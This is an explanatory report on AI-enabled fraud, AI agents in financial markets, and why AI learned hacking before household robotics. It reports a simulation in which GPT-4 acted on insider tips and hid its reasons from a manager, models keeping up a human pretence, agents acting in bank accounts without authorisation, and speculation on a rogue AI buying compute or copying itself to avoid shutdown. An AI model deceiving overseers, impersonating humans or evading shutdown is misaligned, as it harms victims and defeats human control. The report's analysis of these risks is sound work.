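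The best-known real phone attacks of 2025 seem to have relied on human callers. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026) describes an extortion campaign in which attackers compromised dozens of organisations by calling employees and tricking them into granting access. It quotes the security company Mandiant as saying that a live person steers the conversation in such attacks.

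### A week of friendship

In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster befriends a stranger online, builds trust over weeks or months, and then steers them into a fake investment. Criminal syndicates in Southeast Asia run these scams from guarded compounds, often with forced labour. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, including 115 low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. In one division of about 300 people, 87% worked only on making contact and building trust, mostly by text and from scripts.

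The researchers then tested whether a model could do that work. Twenty-two volunteers each chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sent short messages with delays and typos. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About 46% did so when the AI asked and 18% when the human asked. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more, and they sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. When the agent forgot a name or introduced itself twice, it apologised for being forgetful, and people accepted the explanation.

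The trial is weak evidence about how AI compares with human scammers. Only six more people complied with the AI than with the human partners, ten versus four. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, which may explain some of the gap. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss a quota. The volunteers also had to keep talking, while real targets often stop replying. The trial is better evidence that a 2025 model could pass for a friend for a week. Several volunteers became suspicious, but nearly all of them explained their suspicions away.

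Inside scam compounds, AI has mostly been a writing aid. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI from late 2024 reported using ChatGPT daily to polish and translate messages and draft replies. None described a scam that ran without people, or even one that fully automated the trust-building stage. The main barrier was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model. That could change as models get cheaper.

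### Getting the money out

A scammer needs somewhere to receive the stolen money. Banks check who is opening an account, can hold or refuse suspicious transfers, and can freeze an account after a complaint. Criminals therefore use money mules, who receive stolen money in their own accounts and pass it on, sometimes without knowing where it came from. Banks' precautions stop some thefts. An 85-year-old retired physician, one of the volunteers who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's trial, told them he had nearly lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

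Agents in 2024 also struggled with the payment. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024), agents completed 36% of scams overall, but only 20% of those that required a transfer from a victim's bank account. The transfer took 26 actions on a complicated website, where the agents made mistakes. Today's agents can navigate an undocumented research network, so they would probably do much better, but a bank can still refuse a correctly entered transfer.

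Failure also has worse consequences at this stage. An ignored email costs three cents and alerts nobody, so an agent can move on to the next person. But a suspicious transfer can get an account frozen with all the money in it and lead investigators to its owner.

The agent doesn't have to do this part, because the syndicates already have launderers. Gressel and colleagues report that criminals have moved more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. Insiders said that senior staff handle the final extraction because it is too important to risk a mistake, and the researchers expect this to continue. If AI took over all the work of the 87% and the other 13% worked as before, a division of 300 could run with about 39 people. If it instead kept all 300 and trained them for the final stages, it could handle at most 1 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 7.7 times as many victims.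 The need for people in the final stages therefore limits the growth of fraud, but the limit is far above today's level.

Criminals can also get round some of the banks' checks. The FBI says scammers use AI to generate identification documents, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), though this doesn't show how often such documents fool a bank. Once a victim has bought cryptocurrency, the bank can no longer hold the payment. The thief usually needs an exchange to turn the cryptocurrency into ordinary money, though, and many exchanges check identity too.

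In India, attackers have triggered payments without deceiving an account holder. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports a November warning from CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team. Attackers using AI had altered business records or approvals inside financial companies and their suppliers. The companies' own systems then made the payments, which got past the usual checks because the instructions came from a trusted source. In a related campaign, AI tools cut the time between breaking in and the final impact from days to a few hours. Another Indian agency described unauthorised transactions worth tens of millions of rupees. CERT-In didn't say how much was lost in the incidents it described or who was responsible, and nothing published shows whether the thieves kept the money.

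An AI without criminal partners would have to recruit money mules, steal accounts, or open new ones with false papers. Those are mostly social and digital tasks, and no experiment has tested whether an agent can do them over many transfers while banks and the police respond. The AI might also need less ordinary money than a person, since some things it would want, such as computing power, are for sale online.

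### How much fraud is due to AI?

The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 of them, with reported losses of $893 million out of $20.877 billion in total, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). That is about 4% of the losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses and $8.6 billion of losses overall, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

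The true share is probably higher, as the FBI acknowledges, because victims can only report AI they noticed. If the compounds in Gressel and colleagues' interviews are typical, far more than 7% of investment-scam losses involve a language model at some stage. But counting every such case would overstate AI's role, because a scam that used ChatGPT to fix its grammar might have succeeded without it. Some of the complaints counted may also mention AI only because the fake investment was in AI. Nobody has measured how much less people would have lost without AI.

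The Consumer Federation of America estimates that online scams and crimes cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so the AI estimate seems to be the FBI's figure scaled up for unreported crime. It doesn't settle whether an AI agent can run a scam from start to finish either.

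AI companies can see misuse that victims can't. Heiding and Lermen cite OpenAI's report that it had disrupted more than forty malicious networks that were using its models. That count doesn't show what the networks stole, and it excludes anyone running an open model on their own machines, as in the German trial.

### Defences

Filtering messages is hard because a good phishing email looks like an ordinary one. When Czybik and colleagues ran their emails through the university's commercial spam filter, it flagged one of 3,949. Language models may be better at this. In Heiding and colleagues' 2024 tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. But with so few legitimate emails, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which would make it useless in a real inbox.

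Filters do even worse with romance scams, since the early messages are just friendly. Gressel and colleagues gave three widely used safety filters 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations. The filters flagged only a few, all for harmless remarks. One of these filters caught 98% of simulated tax scams, which contain threats. Asking whether the other person is an AI didn't help either. The researchers told three leading models of 2025 to pose as human, then asked them this in 300 separate sessions, and the models kept up the pretence every time.

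Training staff to spot phishing has a poor record. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) found it ineffective among 12,511 people at an American financial technology company. But explicit warnings more than halved the share of people who gave information to an AI caller in a study by Figueiredo and colleagues. Perhaps warnings work when they are specific and recent, while people forget general training before a scam message arrives.

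Czybik and colleagues put more trust in technical measures that limit the damage, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and giving each account only the access its owner needs. These measures protect an employer whose staff click a bad link, but they do little for someone who sends their own savings to a person they trust. In that case, the bank may be the only one able to object.

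## Could AI agents make money or do damage in financial markets?

AI agents could both make money and do damage in financial markets. A newcomer trading honestly would earn much less than people often imagine, because its own orders would move the price against it. Stealing from flawed cryptocurrency software pays far better. The best model in a May 2026 test took $35 million that way in simulation. Trading agents could also do damage unintentionally if many similar ones sold at the same moment.

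Markets fit the argument that AI can be dangerous without physical skill, because traders act by sending messages, prices, company reports and news all arrive as data, and feedback is fast and exact. But unlike a file system, a market includes other traders who try to outguess the agent. In LeCun's terms, the next state of a market depends on what everyone else expects it to be. Once a pattern becomes predictable, people trade on it until it disappears, so skill with text lets an agent trade but doesn't give it an advantage over other traders.

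An AI agent could make money or do damage in financial markets in four ways: trading honestly on better predictions, manipulating prices with deceptive orders or false news, colluding with other algorithms without agreeing to, and stealing from financial software.

### Do language models trade well?

The usual way to test a trading strategy is a backtest, which calculates what the strategy would have earned at past prices. Backtests can overstate how well language models trade, because a model trained on text from 2024 may have learned which shares rose that year. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) therefore tested 21 models on live prices, which could not have been in their training data.

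*When Agents Trade* (2025), another live test, concludes that agents can trade profitably and often do better than buying an asset and holding it. Results varied widely between agents and assets. DeepFundAgent made 8.6% on Tesla shares, while InvestorAgent made 41% when it ran on GPT-4.1.

This is weak evidence of skill. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025 and the paper in October, so the live test lasted six months at most. The paper reports each strategy's Sharpe ratio, which is its return above that of a safe investment divided by how much the return fluctuates, scaled to a year. Over six months, luck alone typically shifts this ratio by about 1.4 in either direction, which is as large as DeepFundAgent's score of 1.39 on Tesla. InvestorAgent's 6.47 is much higher, but it comes from a single share and one of many pairings of agent and model, so a few well-timed bets could explain it.

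Models did worse in a contest with real money. In autumn 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two weeks. Two made a profit and four lost money, including two that lost more than half their stake. Today's models would probably do better, but a better model gives its user no advantage over rival traders who can use it too.

### What a small edge is worth

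Suppose that an agent does have an edge, and can find a trade every day that is worth 0.3% more than it costs. That is a generous assumption, since it would more than double an investor's money in a year. The agent still has a problem, which is that buying pushes the price up. Studies of large orders find that the price moves roughly with the square root of the order's share of the day's trading. With an illustrative 2% as the multiplier,

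profit = trade × (edge − 2% × √(trade ÷ daily volume))

In a market where $100 million changes hands each day, a $1 million trade is 1% of the volume. The square root of 0.01 is 0.1, so price impact costs 0.2%. That leaves 0.1% of $1 million, or $1,000.

No other trade size does better. Half as much would earn about $790 and twice as much about $340, and at $2.25 million the price impact cancels the whole edge. Setting the derivative of the profit to zero shows that the best trade always gives up two-thirds of the edge to price impact, and that

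best profit = 4 × edge^3 × daily volume ÷ (27 × 0.02^2)

Profit therefore grows in proportion to the volume, but with the cube of the edge.

| Daily volume | Edge | Best trade | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.3% | $1 million | $1,000 |
| $100 million | 0.6% | $4 million | $8,000 |
| $100 million | 0.9% | $9 million | $27,000 |
| $10 billion | 0.3% | $100 million | $100,000 |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | $11 million | $3,700 |

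The last row is probably the most realistic for a heavily traded share, because so many people study those shares that little edge remains.

An AI seeking resources could use $1,000 a day to pay for about six runs like those in which GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's test network, but it would need $1 million to start. If it started with $10,000 and gained the full 0.3% every trading day, it would take about six years to reach $1 million, even if its orders never moved the price. Borrowing would speed this up, but a few bad days could then wipe out its money.

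Spreading trades across many markets helps more. Independent edges in a hundred markets would bring in $100,000 a day, or about $25 million a year. Earning $1 billion a year would take 4,000 such markets, with $4 billion tied up in trades. Some investment firms operate on this scale, but a new one would be conspicuous.

Competition reduces the profit further. If ten agents find the same edge, and each chooses its best trade given what the others do, they make about $290 in total instead of $1,000. This is a good reason to doubt that AIs all running on similar models could get rich by trading.

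Karnofsky lists trading among the ways AIs without bodies could make money, and he has in mind AIs far better than today's. With a 3% edge, the formula gives $1 million a day in the same $100 million market. But the agent's orders would have to be as large as the market's entire normal volume, which any competent surveillance team would notice.

### Moving the price on purpose

A manipulator can create a trading edge instead of having to find one. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and posted a false report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost about 1% of its value, or some $136 billion, within minutes. It recovered almost as quickly once people learned the report was false.

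Trading orders can do similar damage without any false news. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, a fund company used a program to sell $4.1 billion of contracts that track the S&P 500. The program adjusted its pace to trading volume and ignored the price. According to the joint report by the US market regulators, fast-trading firms began passing the contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9%. A five-second trading pause helped stop the fall, and the index regained most of the loss within the hour.

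Five years later, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders you intend to cancel. Economists still dispute how much he contributed to the crash, but his methods needed only a computer and a trading account.

An agent could write a false report or place deceptive orders even if its developers didn't ask it to. In a 2023 simulation by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, GPT-4 worked as a trader under pressure to perform. It often acted on an illegal insider tip and then hid the reason from its manager. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in a speech summarised by Regulation Tomorrow (2024) that trading algorithms might learn that amplifying a shock is profitable.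 In 2025 Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve said that agents told to maximise profit might end up coordinating to manipulate markets, according to InvestmentNews. Both warnings are about what training could reward, not real cases.

Manipulation also leaves evidence. The false price lasts only minutes, so the manipulator has to hold a position before the news breaks, and investigators can look up who held one.

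### Colluding without an agreement

Two agents with the same edge make the most money together if both hold back. In the $100 million market, they earn $500 each if they split the best trade and $432 each if both trade more to compete. An agent that competes while the other holds back makes $576. Cheating gains that agent $76 once, but costs it $68 on every later day if the other agent responds by competing. Agents that trade in the same market every day therefore have a reason to hold back without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion.

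In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market whose best-informed traders were algorithms that learned by trial and error. The algorithms kept their profits above the competitive level without agreement, communication or intent.

This happened in two ways. In some markets, the algorithms learned to punish aggressive trading. When the price suggested that a rival had traded aggressively, they did the same for a while and then returned to trading with restraint. In other markets, there was no punishment. Algorithms that lost money on a few aggressive trades early on stopped trying them, and because they all learned in the same way, they all became too cautious. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". It is evidence against the view that AI must understand the world before it can do harm in it, since here the harm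 came from learning badly.

*Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* reports similar evidence from outside finance. When researchers changed a rival seller's price, a trained pricing algorithm lowered its own price after a cut and generally raised it after an increase, as a colluding seller would.

These simulations have only a few participants. Real markets have many more, and any of them can profit by breaking the pattern. The harm would also be fairly mild. Other investors would get worse prices, and prices would reflect less information, because colluding agents trade less on what they know ($1 million instead of $1.44 million in the example). But the collusion would be hard to prosecute, since the law generally requires an agreement.

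### Stealing from smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that holds money and pays it out according to its code. It runs on a blockchain, the shared public record behind a cryptocurrency. The code is usually public, and no employee approves the payments. An attacker can copy the blockchain, rehearse the theft on the copy, and attack the real contract only once the theft works. No other financial target gives an attacker such exact feedback and unlimited retries. In November 2025 an attacker exploited a rounding error in the code of Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading service, to take more than $120 million.

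In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, tested ten models on copies of 405 smart contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Together, the models robbed 207 of them. Some models had probably read about the original thefts, so the contracts robbed after the models' training data ended are a fairer test. Three models together robbed 19 of those 34 contracts, for a simulated $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that money, and the size of a theft depended mainly on how much the contract held, not on how complicated its code was.

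The researchers also looked for new flaws, as a thief would have to. They ran two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known weaknesses, and each found two exploitable flaws, together worth $3,694. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218. That's a poor return, but costs were falling fast. The newest Claude model needed about two-thirds fewer tokens per successful theft than one released six months earlier. If the cost of the whole search fell by the same proportion, the same two flaws would yield a profit of about $2,500.

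A follow-up in May 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues), tested models on 12 contracts that thieves had stolen from since January. In simulation, Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model.

Anthropic's researchers also found that the simulated takings had been doubling every 0.7 months since Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. That rate can't last, because a year of it would multiply them about 145,000 times, far beyond what smart contracts hold. The totals also depend heavily on which few contracts are in the test.

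The $35 million figure covers 12 contracts already known to have a flaw worth exploiting, which saves an attacker most of the searching, so it doesn't estimate what an agent could steal tomorrow. Rivals also act quickly. Four days after an agent found one of the two new flaws, a real thief took about $1,000 through it, and someone else rescued the money exposed by the other. Developers can run the same agents on a contract before releasing it, but a thief needs only one unchecked contract holding a lot of money.

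### Accounts, surveillance and halts

An agent that trades shares needs an account in somebody's name. Brokers check identity, exchanges record every order, and regulators can trace a suspicious profit to its owner and seize it. Exchanges also pause trading when prices move too quickly, which cuts short the panic that a manipulator relies on. These obstacles apply largely regardless of whether an AI understands the physical world, and they protect markets better than a lack of that understanding does.

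An agent can use someone else's account if the owner gives it access, and it could also steal one. In a survey by the Bank of England and the UK's financial regulator, 46% of firms that answered in full used agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Customers also let agents into their accounts. Barr said in November 2026 that major banks had found agents trying to act in retail accounts without proof that the customer had authorised it, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

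Cryptocurrency doesn't require an account, because any person or program that can generate a secret key can hold it. Transactions are public, so investigators can follow stolen funds for years, and some issuers can freeze their coins. Determined thieves can still get past these obstacles. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit and quickly moved much of it out of reach. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea, and it is unclear how well an AI working alone, without a state behind it, would do.

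### When many agents act alike

Central banks worry more about thousands of similar agents than about one clever one. Suppose 100 agents each trade $100,000 in the $100 million market. If each decides independently whether to buy or sell, most of the orders cancel out, and the typical imbalance of about $1 million moves the price by 0.2%. If all 100 sell, the imbalance is $10 million and the price falls by 0.63%. The fall may then trigger other agents' loss limits, making them sell too. The selling program of 2010 similarly sold faster in response to trading it had helped cause.

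Barr raised a version of this concern, that traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data could react to news in the same way. He added that a shared flaw or a manipulated input could then disrupt markets more widely. If most traders used the same model, a false story would only have to fool that model, whereas the false tweet of 2013 had to fool many different people and programs.

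The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, gave a similar warning in June 2026. According to The Asian Banker, it said that firms relying on the same few providers of models, computing and data could end up behaving alike and deepen a downturn. In August, its chair, Andrew Bailey, told G20 finance ministers that growing leverage (investing with borrowed money) and frontier AI were both risks (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The two could be worse together, because investors who have borrowed often have to sell when prices fall.

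This is mostly a forecast. In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). A year later the Bank was more worried, but it still thought agents were used only to a limited extent in the most important financial functions, and Barr said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said in June that trading firms mostly gave autonomous AI lower-risk work such as research. In *Agents of change* (2026), she named hacking, not trading, as her "most proximate financial stability concern".

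There is little experimental evidence either way. *Project Logos* (2026), run by the Bank for International Settlements and the British and German central banks, is still under way. It will put language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market to see when their decisions converge. The project compares them with managers that follow fixed rules, which is sensible because markets were prone to herding long before language models.

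Bank deposits raise the same problem. An agent that watches interest rates or signs that a bank is in trouble could move its owner's savings in seconds, and if millions of agents did this at once, a bank could run out of cash before anyone could respond. The experts in Crosman (2026), *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, think this is unlikely soon, because of technical hurdles and because most depositors rarely move their money. But that inertia protects banks only while people make the decisions themselves, and convenience is a good reason to let agents make them. Breeden suggests that regulators may need the equivalent of a kill switch to stop trading agents across a whole market if faulty models cause a crash.

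### What money buys an AI

An AI without a body could use money to rent computers, buy software and stolen passwords, and pay people who never learn who hired them. Some sellers accept cryptocurrency. If renting an advanced AI chip costs $3 an hour, $35 million would pay for about 1,300 of them for a year, which could keep many copies of a capable model running. But the leading AI companies use hundreds of thousands of chips, so this wouldn't let a rogue AI outbuild them.

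An AI that made money would still face limits on what it could do with the money. It can't legally own a company, sign a lease or hold a bank account, so it needs a person to do these things for it, and that person can keep the money or go to the police. A new data centre takes many months to build however much the buyer pays, and large orders for chips attract attention. The company that runs the AI can still switch it off, unless the AI has already copied itself somewhere else.

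Trading and theft may be harder ways for an AI agent to get resources than working for a company that relies on it. The company may give the agent a budget, computers and the authority to approve purchases, and nobody will investigate the agent for having them.

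## Why did AI learn hacking before housework?

AI learned hacking before housework mostly because software gives it much more to learn from. The internet is full of code, and a machine can check in seconds whether an attack worked. Few people had recorded in detail how hands make a bed until robot companies began collecting such data. Robots are now catching up unevenly. Driverless cars crash less often than people do, but a leading humanoid robot still fails at almost half of the chores it attempts in unfamiliar homes.

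### Moravec's observation

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this order in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that matching a one-year-old's ability to see and move around was very hard and perhaps impossible. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes the passage in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. People now call this Moravec's paradox, and LeCun's contrast between theorems and household chores is a version of it.

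Moravec's explanation was that animals have spent about a billion years evolving to sense and move better, so our brains do both very well without our noticing. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and he thought it seems hard only because we haven't yet mastered it.

Erdil (2024) refines this account in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. He puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes and the information in the brain's connections at about 100 million megabytes, so our genes can't contain our skills. Evolution can only have given us a body, a brain structure and a good way of learning. It would have improved these most for abilities that are both old and valuable for survival and reproduction. One sign of such an ability is that nearly everyone is about equally good at it, as with walking. In mathematical research, by contrast, Erdil thinks some people could easily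 be ten times as productive as others.

Hacking is like mathematics in that most people can't do it at all and a few are brilliant at it. In December 2024, Erdil expected AI to automate mathematics, AI research and software engineering before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons, and so far he has been right about the order.

### Data and checking

*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, accepts the evolutionary explanation but treats the paradox as a problem of missing data. Nobody posts instructions online for how to move your arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and couldn't put it into words anyway.

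The company tested its robots on household challenges that the roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed, such as turning a sock inside out and using a key. It started with a model that had already learned from many other robot tasks and fine-tuned it on each challenge, usually with less than nine hours of new data. The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average. When the company fine-tuned a standard model of images and text instead, the robots never succeeded. This is good evidence for the data explanation, because the main difference between the two models was the first one's earlier training on robot tasks.

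Quick checking matters too. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) includes the cost of reward signals, the feedback that tells a system whether it succeeded, among the things a forecaster should consider. In a capture-the-flag challenge, checking whether the agent has retrieved the hidden text takes almost no time or money. Robots need real trials, because simulators still get some of the physics and visual detail wrong. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports more than 700 real trials on each of three tasks, run just to measure where robot policies fail. A policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into movements. Failed attempts also cost more in a kitchen than on a test machine.

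Persuasion is a useful test because the evolutionary and data explanations predict different results. People have always depended on influencing one another, so Moravec's account suggests that persuasion should be hard for machines. Yet language models change more minds in text conversations than champion debaters do. Erdil answers that evolution did little to improve basic communication until recently, because communicating well is not much use when everyone else does it badly. The data explanation requires no such exception, since people have written down an enormous number of arguments.

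### Did researchers create the paradox by choosing the tasks?

Narayanan thinks the paradox is neither true nor useful. He argues that nobody has tested it by comparing how hard a sample of all tasks is for people and for AI. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring how bright an image is, and mostly avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. That leaves the tasks that are hard for one and easy for the other.

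A small example shows how strong this effect could be. Imagine 100 tasks whose difficulty for people has no connection with their difficulty for machines, with 25 tasks in each of the four combinations. Researchers study all 50 tasks that are hard for only one side, but only 5 of the 25 that are easy for both and 5 of the 25 that are hard for both. Among the 60 tasks they study, the correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is

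(5 × 5 − 25 × 25) ÷ (30 × 30) ≈ −0.67

The paradox would look well supported even though the choice of tasks had created it.

Narayanan also objects that the reasoning programs Moravec praised worked only in narrow settings with fully specified rules. He points out that the paradox did not predict the abrupt improvement in computer vision around 2012, which came from ideas that mostly predated Moravec's book. Until then, vision had been a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines.

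These are strong objections to the popular version of the paradox, in which whatever people find hard is easy for AI. They are weaker against Moravec's own claim, which compared reasoning with perception and movement. The choice of tasks also can't explain why agents took over AISI's Zero Energy network while robots struggle to make beds.

Under Physical Intelligence's version of the paradox, a physical skill would become learnable once enough data exists, so the paradox would be temporary. But data may not be enough. Narayanan attributes the delay in computer vision to a lack of computing power, because researchers began using graphics chips for AI only around the time the delay ended.

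### Robots in strangers' homes

In September 2026 Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, tested whether its robots could tidy a living room, make a bed or fold towels in 30 homes they had never entered. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a model that hadn't first learned from Figure's large dataset of human behaviour. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) gives the count as 237 of 420.

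Figure ran this test itself, but its rules were strict. According to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety. On the other hand, the robots had already practised these three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new. If a household wanted all three chores done, and each succeeded 56% of the time independently of the others, the chance would be

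0.56^3 ≈ 0.18

Robots do much worse when the task itself is new. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compares twelve policies for humanoid robots, and the one that did best on new tasks succeeded only 25.2% of the time on them, compared with 80.2% on tasks it had trained on. In the simulated tests of *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), no policy succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. None could handle object permanence, the knowledge that a thing still exists when you can't see it, which babies usually acquire in their first year. They failed because they can't use what they saw earlier, which is a limitation of their design and doesn't show that AI in general can't learn object permanence.

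Robots do best where people can arrange the surroundings to suit them. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that warehouse robots pick and move many kinds of items with over 99% reliability, but that assembling flat-pack furniture was still at an early research stage. In a ten-month BMW pilot in 2025, Figure's older robot worked behind extra safety barriers and moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds.

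Companies are starting to sell household robots anyway. 1X is taking orders for a $20,000 robot that will have only basic autonomy, so owners can book a remote human to supervise harder jobs. In China, the first 100 SeeLight S1 robots had entered household testing by June, according to Shen and Du (2026) in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*.

### Driverless cars

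Driving depends on perception and movement, which Moravec thought were difficult for machines, but AI already drives well on city streets. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 841. An independent study by IIHS, a safety institute funded by insurers, covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

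Waymo's cars have done worse on freeways. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. One had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, having offered them in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

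The ban doesn't contradict the safety record, because the comparison with human drivers covers surface streets, according to an earlier edition of Waymo's safety page. It does show that a car can be safer than people on average and still make mistakes that few people would make. The mistake with the patrol car was arguably as much social as physical, since the Waymo had to understand what the officer was trying to do.

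Driving came before housework partly because it demands less precision. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when crossing a room but not when grasping a glass, and a moving robot doesn't have to judge how hard to grip. This order doesn't fit the evolutionary explanation well, because evolution has had far longer to perfect moving around obstacles, which animals did long before anyone handled bedding. Waymo's success still took time, as Narayanan notes that it started testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, so expensive failures seem to slow learning without preventing it.

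### Is a clumsy AI a safe AI?

An AI's failure at a child's task would be reassuring if dangerous skills came later than childish ones. Hacking came earlier, so failing to load a dishwasher is very weak evidence that an AI can't break into a network. Suppose that you think an AI is equally likely to be a dangerous hacker or harmless. Suppose also that 95% of dangerous hackers and 99% of harmless AIs would fail a housework test. If it fails, the probability that it is dangerous falls only from 50% to

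0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.99) ≈ 49%

Robots sometimes fail at housework because of their hardware rather than a lack of understanding. Physical Intelligence's robot couldn't hang up an inside-out shirt because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve. The models that control robots are also usually not the ones that AISI tested on its networks, so weakness in one is little evidence of weakness in the other.

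Failures are more informative about a danger when they occur in the environment where the harm would occur. The agents that couldn't foresee hidden side effects in a company's software had a weakness that could also hamper an intruder, while a robot's tendency to drop plates matters for dangers that require physical skill. A safety rule that applied only once AI matched people at everything, including physical tasks, would therefore come too late for hacking and fraud.

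### Does the gap buy time?

A more hopeful reading is that society has time to prepare before AI becomes physically dangerous. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a robot safety organisation, argue that digital AI acts on the physical world only through people, while physical AI acts on it directly. If so, while physical AI lags behind digital AI, an AI needs people to carry out its physical plans, and they can refuse. Meanwhile, people could learn from digital incidents and improve their defences.

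But people can be deceived, and some machines already take commands over networks. The extra time also helps only if someone uses it to prepare. Narayanan argues that policymakers had more than 15 years to prepare for driverless cars and are only now reacting to them. He calls it "false comfort" to assume that robotics will stay hard, because a breakthrough could come tomorrow.

Narayanan takes comfort instead from how slowly people adopt new technologies. Electric power, for example, took about 40 years to replace steam in factories. The argument applies better to robots than to hacking, because a large force of robots needs factories, parts and batteries, while an attacker can copy a program in minutes and doesn't need anyone else to adopt it.

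### How long could it last?

Forecasters disagree about the gap partly because they disagree about its cause. Erdil expects jobs that need dexterity to be automated last, because evolution has optimised those skills so heavily, but gives no dates. LeCun thinks that within five years the field might at best be on a good path to human-level AI, and only with a different kind of system. Physical Intelligence is more optimistic because it expects each new skill to need less data as its models improve.

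The shortage of data may be easing. Figure says its dataset of human behaviour, Index, grows by about 35 minutes of recorded experience every second. At that rate, Index would take under eight hours to add 16,000 hours, which is about how long the four-year-old in LeCun's example has been awake. Figure also reports that performance rises predictably with more of this data, as it does for language models. But recordings of people probably leave out much of what a hand feels, and they don't show how a robot's own body will respond.

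Some past forecasts underestimated how fast robots would improve. Holson designed his challenges to need better hardware than robots had, but robots completed almost all of them within three months. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots with simple grippers and no sense of touch could do. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain called adapting to new objects, places and tasks the main bottleneck, and noted that few robots had shown it. Seven months later, Figure's home trials provided some evidence of adapting to new homes and objects, but none of adapting to new tasks.

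AI's digital skill could shorten the gap, since much of robotics is software. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) applies recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps improve its own software, to robot-control programs. In simulation, one round of improvement raised the average success rate from 26% to 55% on the test's ten generalisation tasks and from 31% to 59% on its six precision tasks. Success at stacking bowls rose from 0% to 86%, but making toast stayed at 29% and inserting a key reached only 18%.

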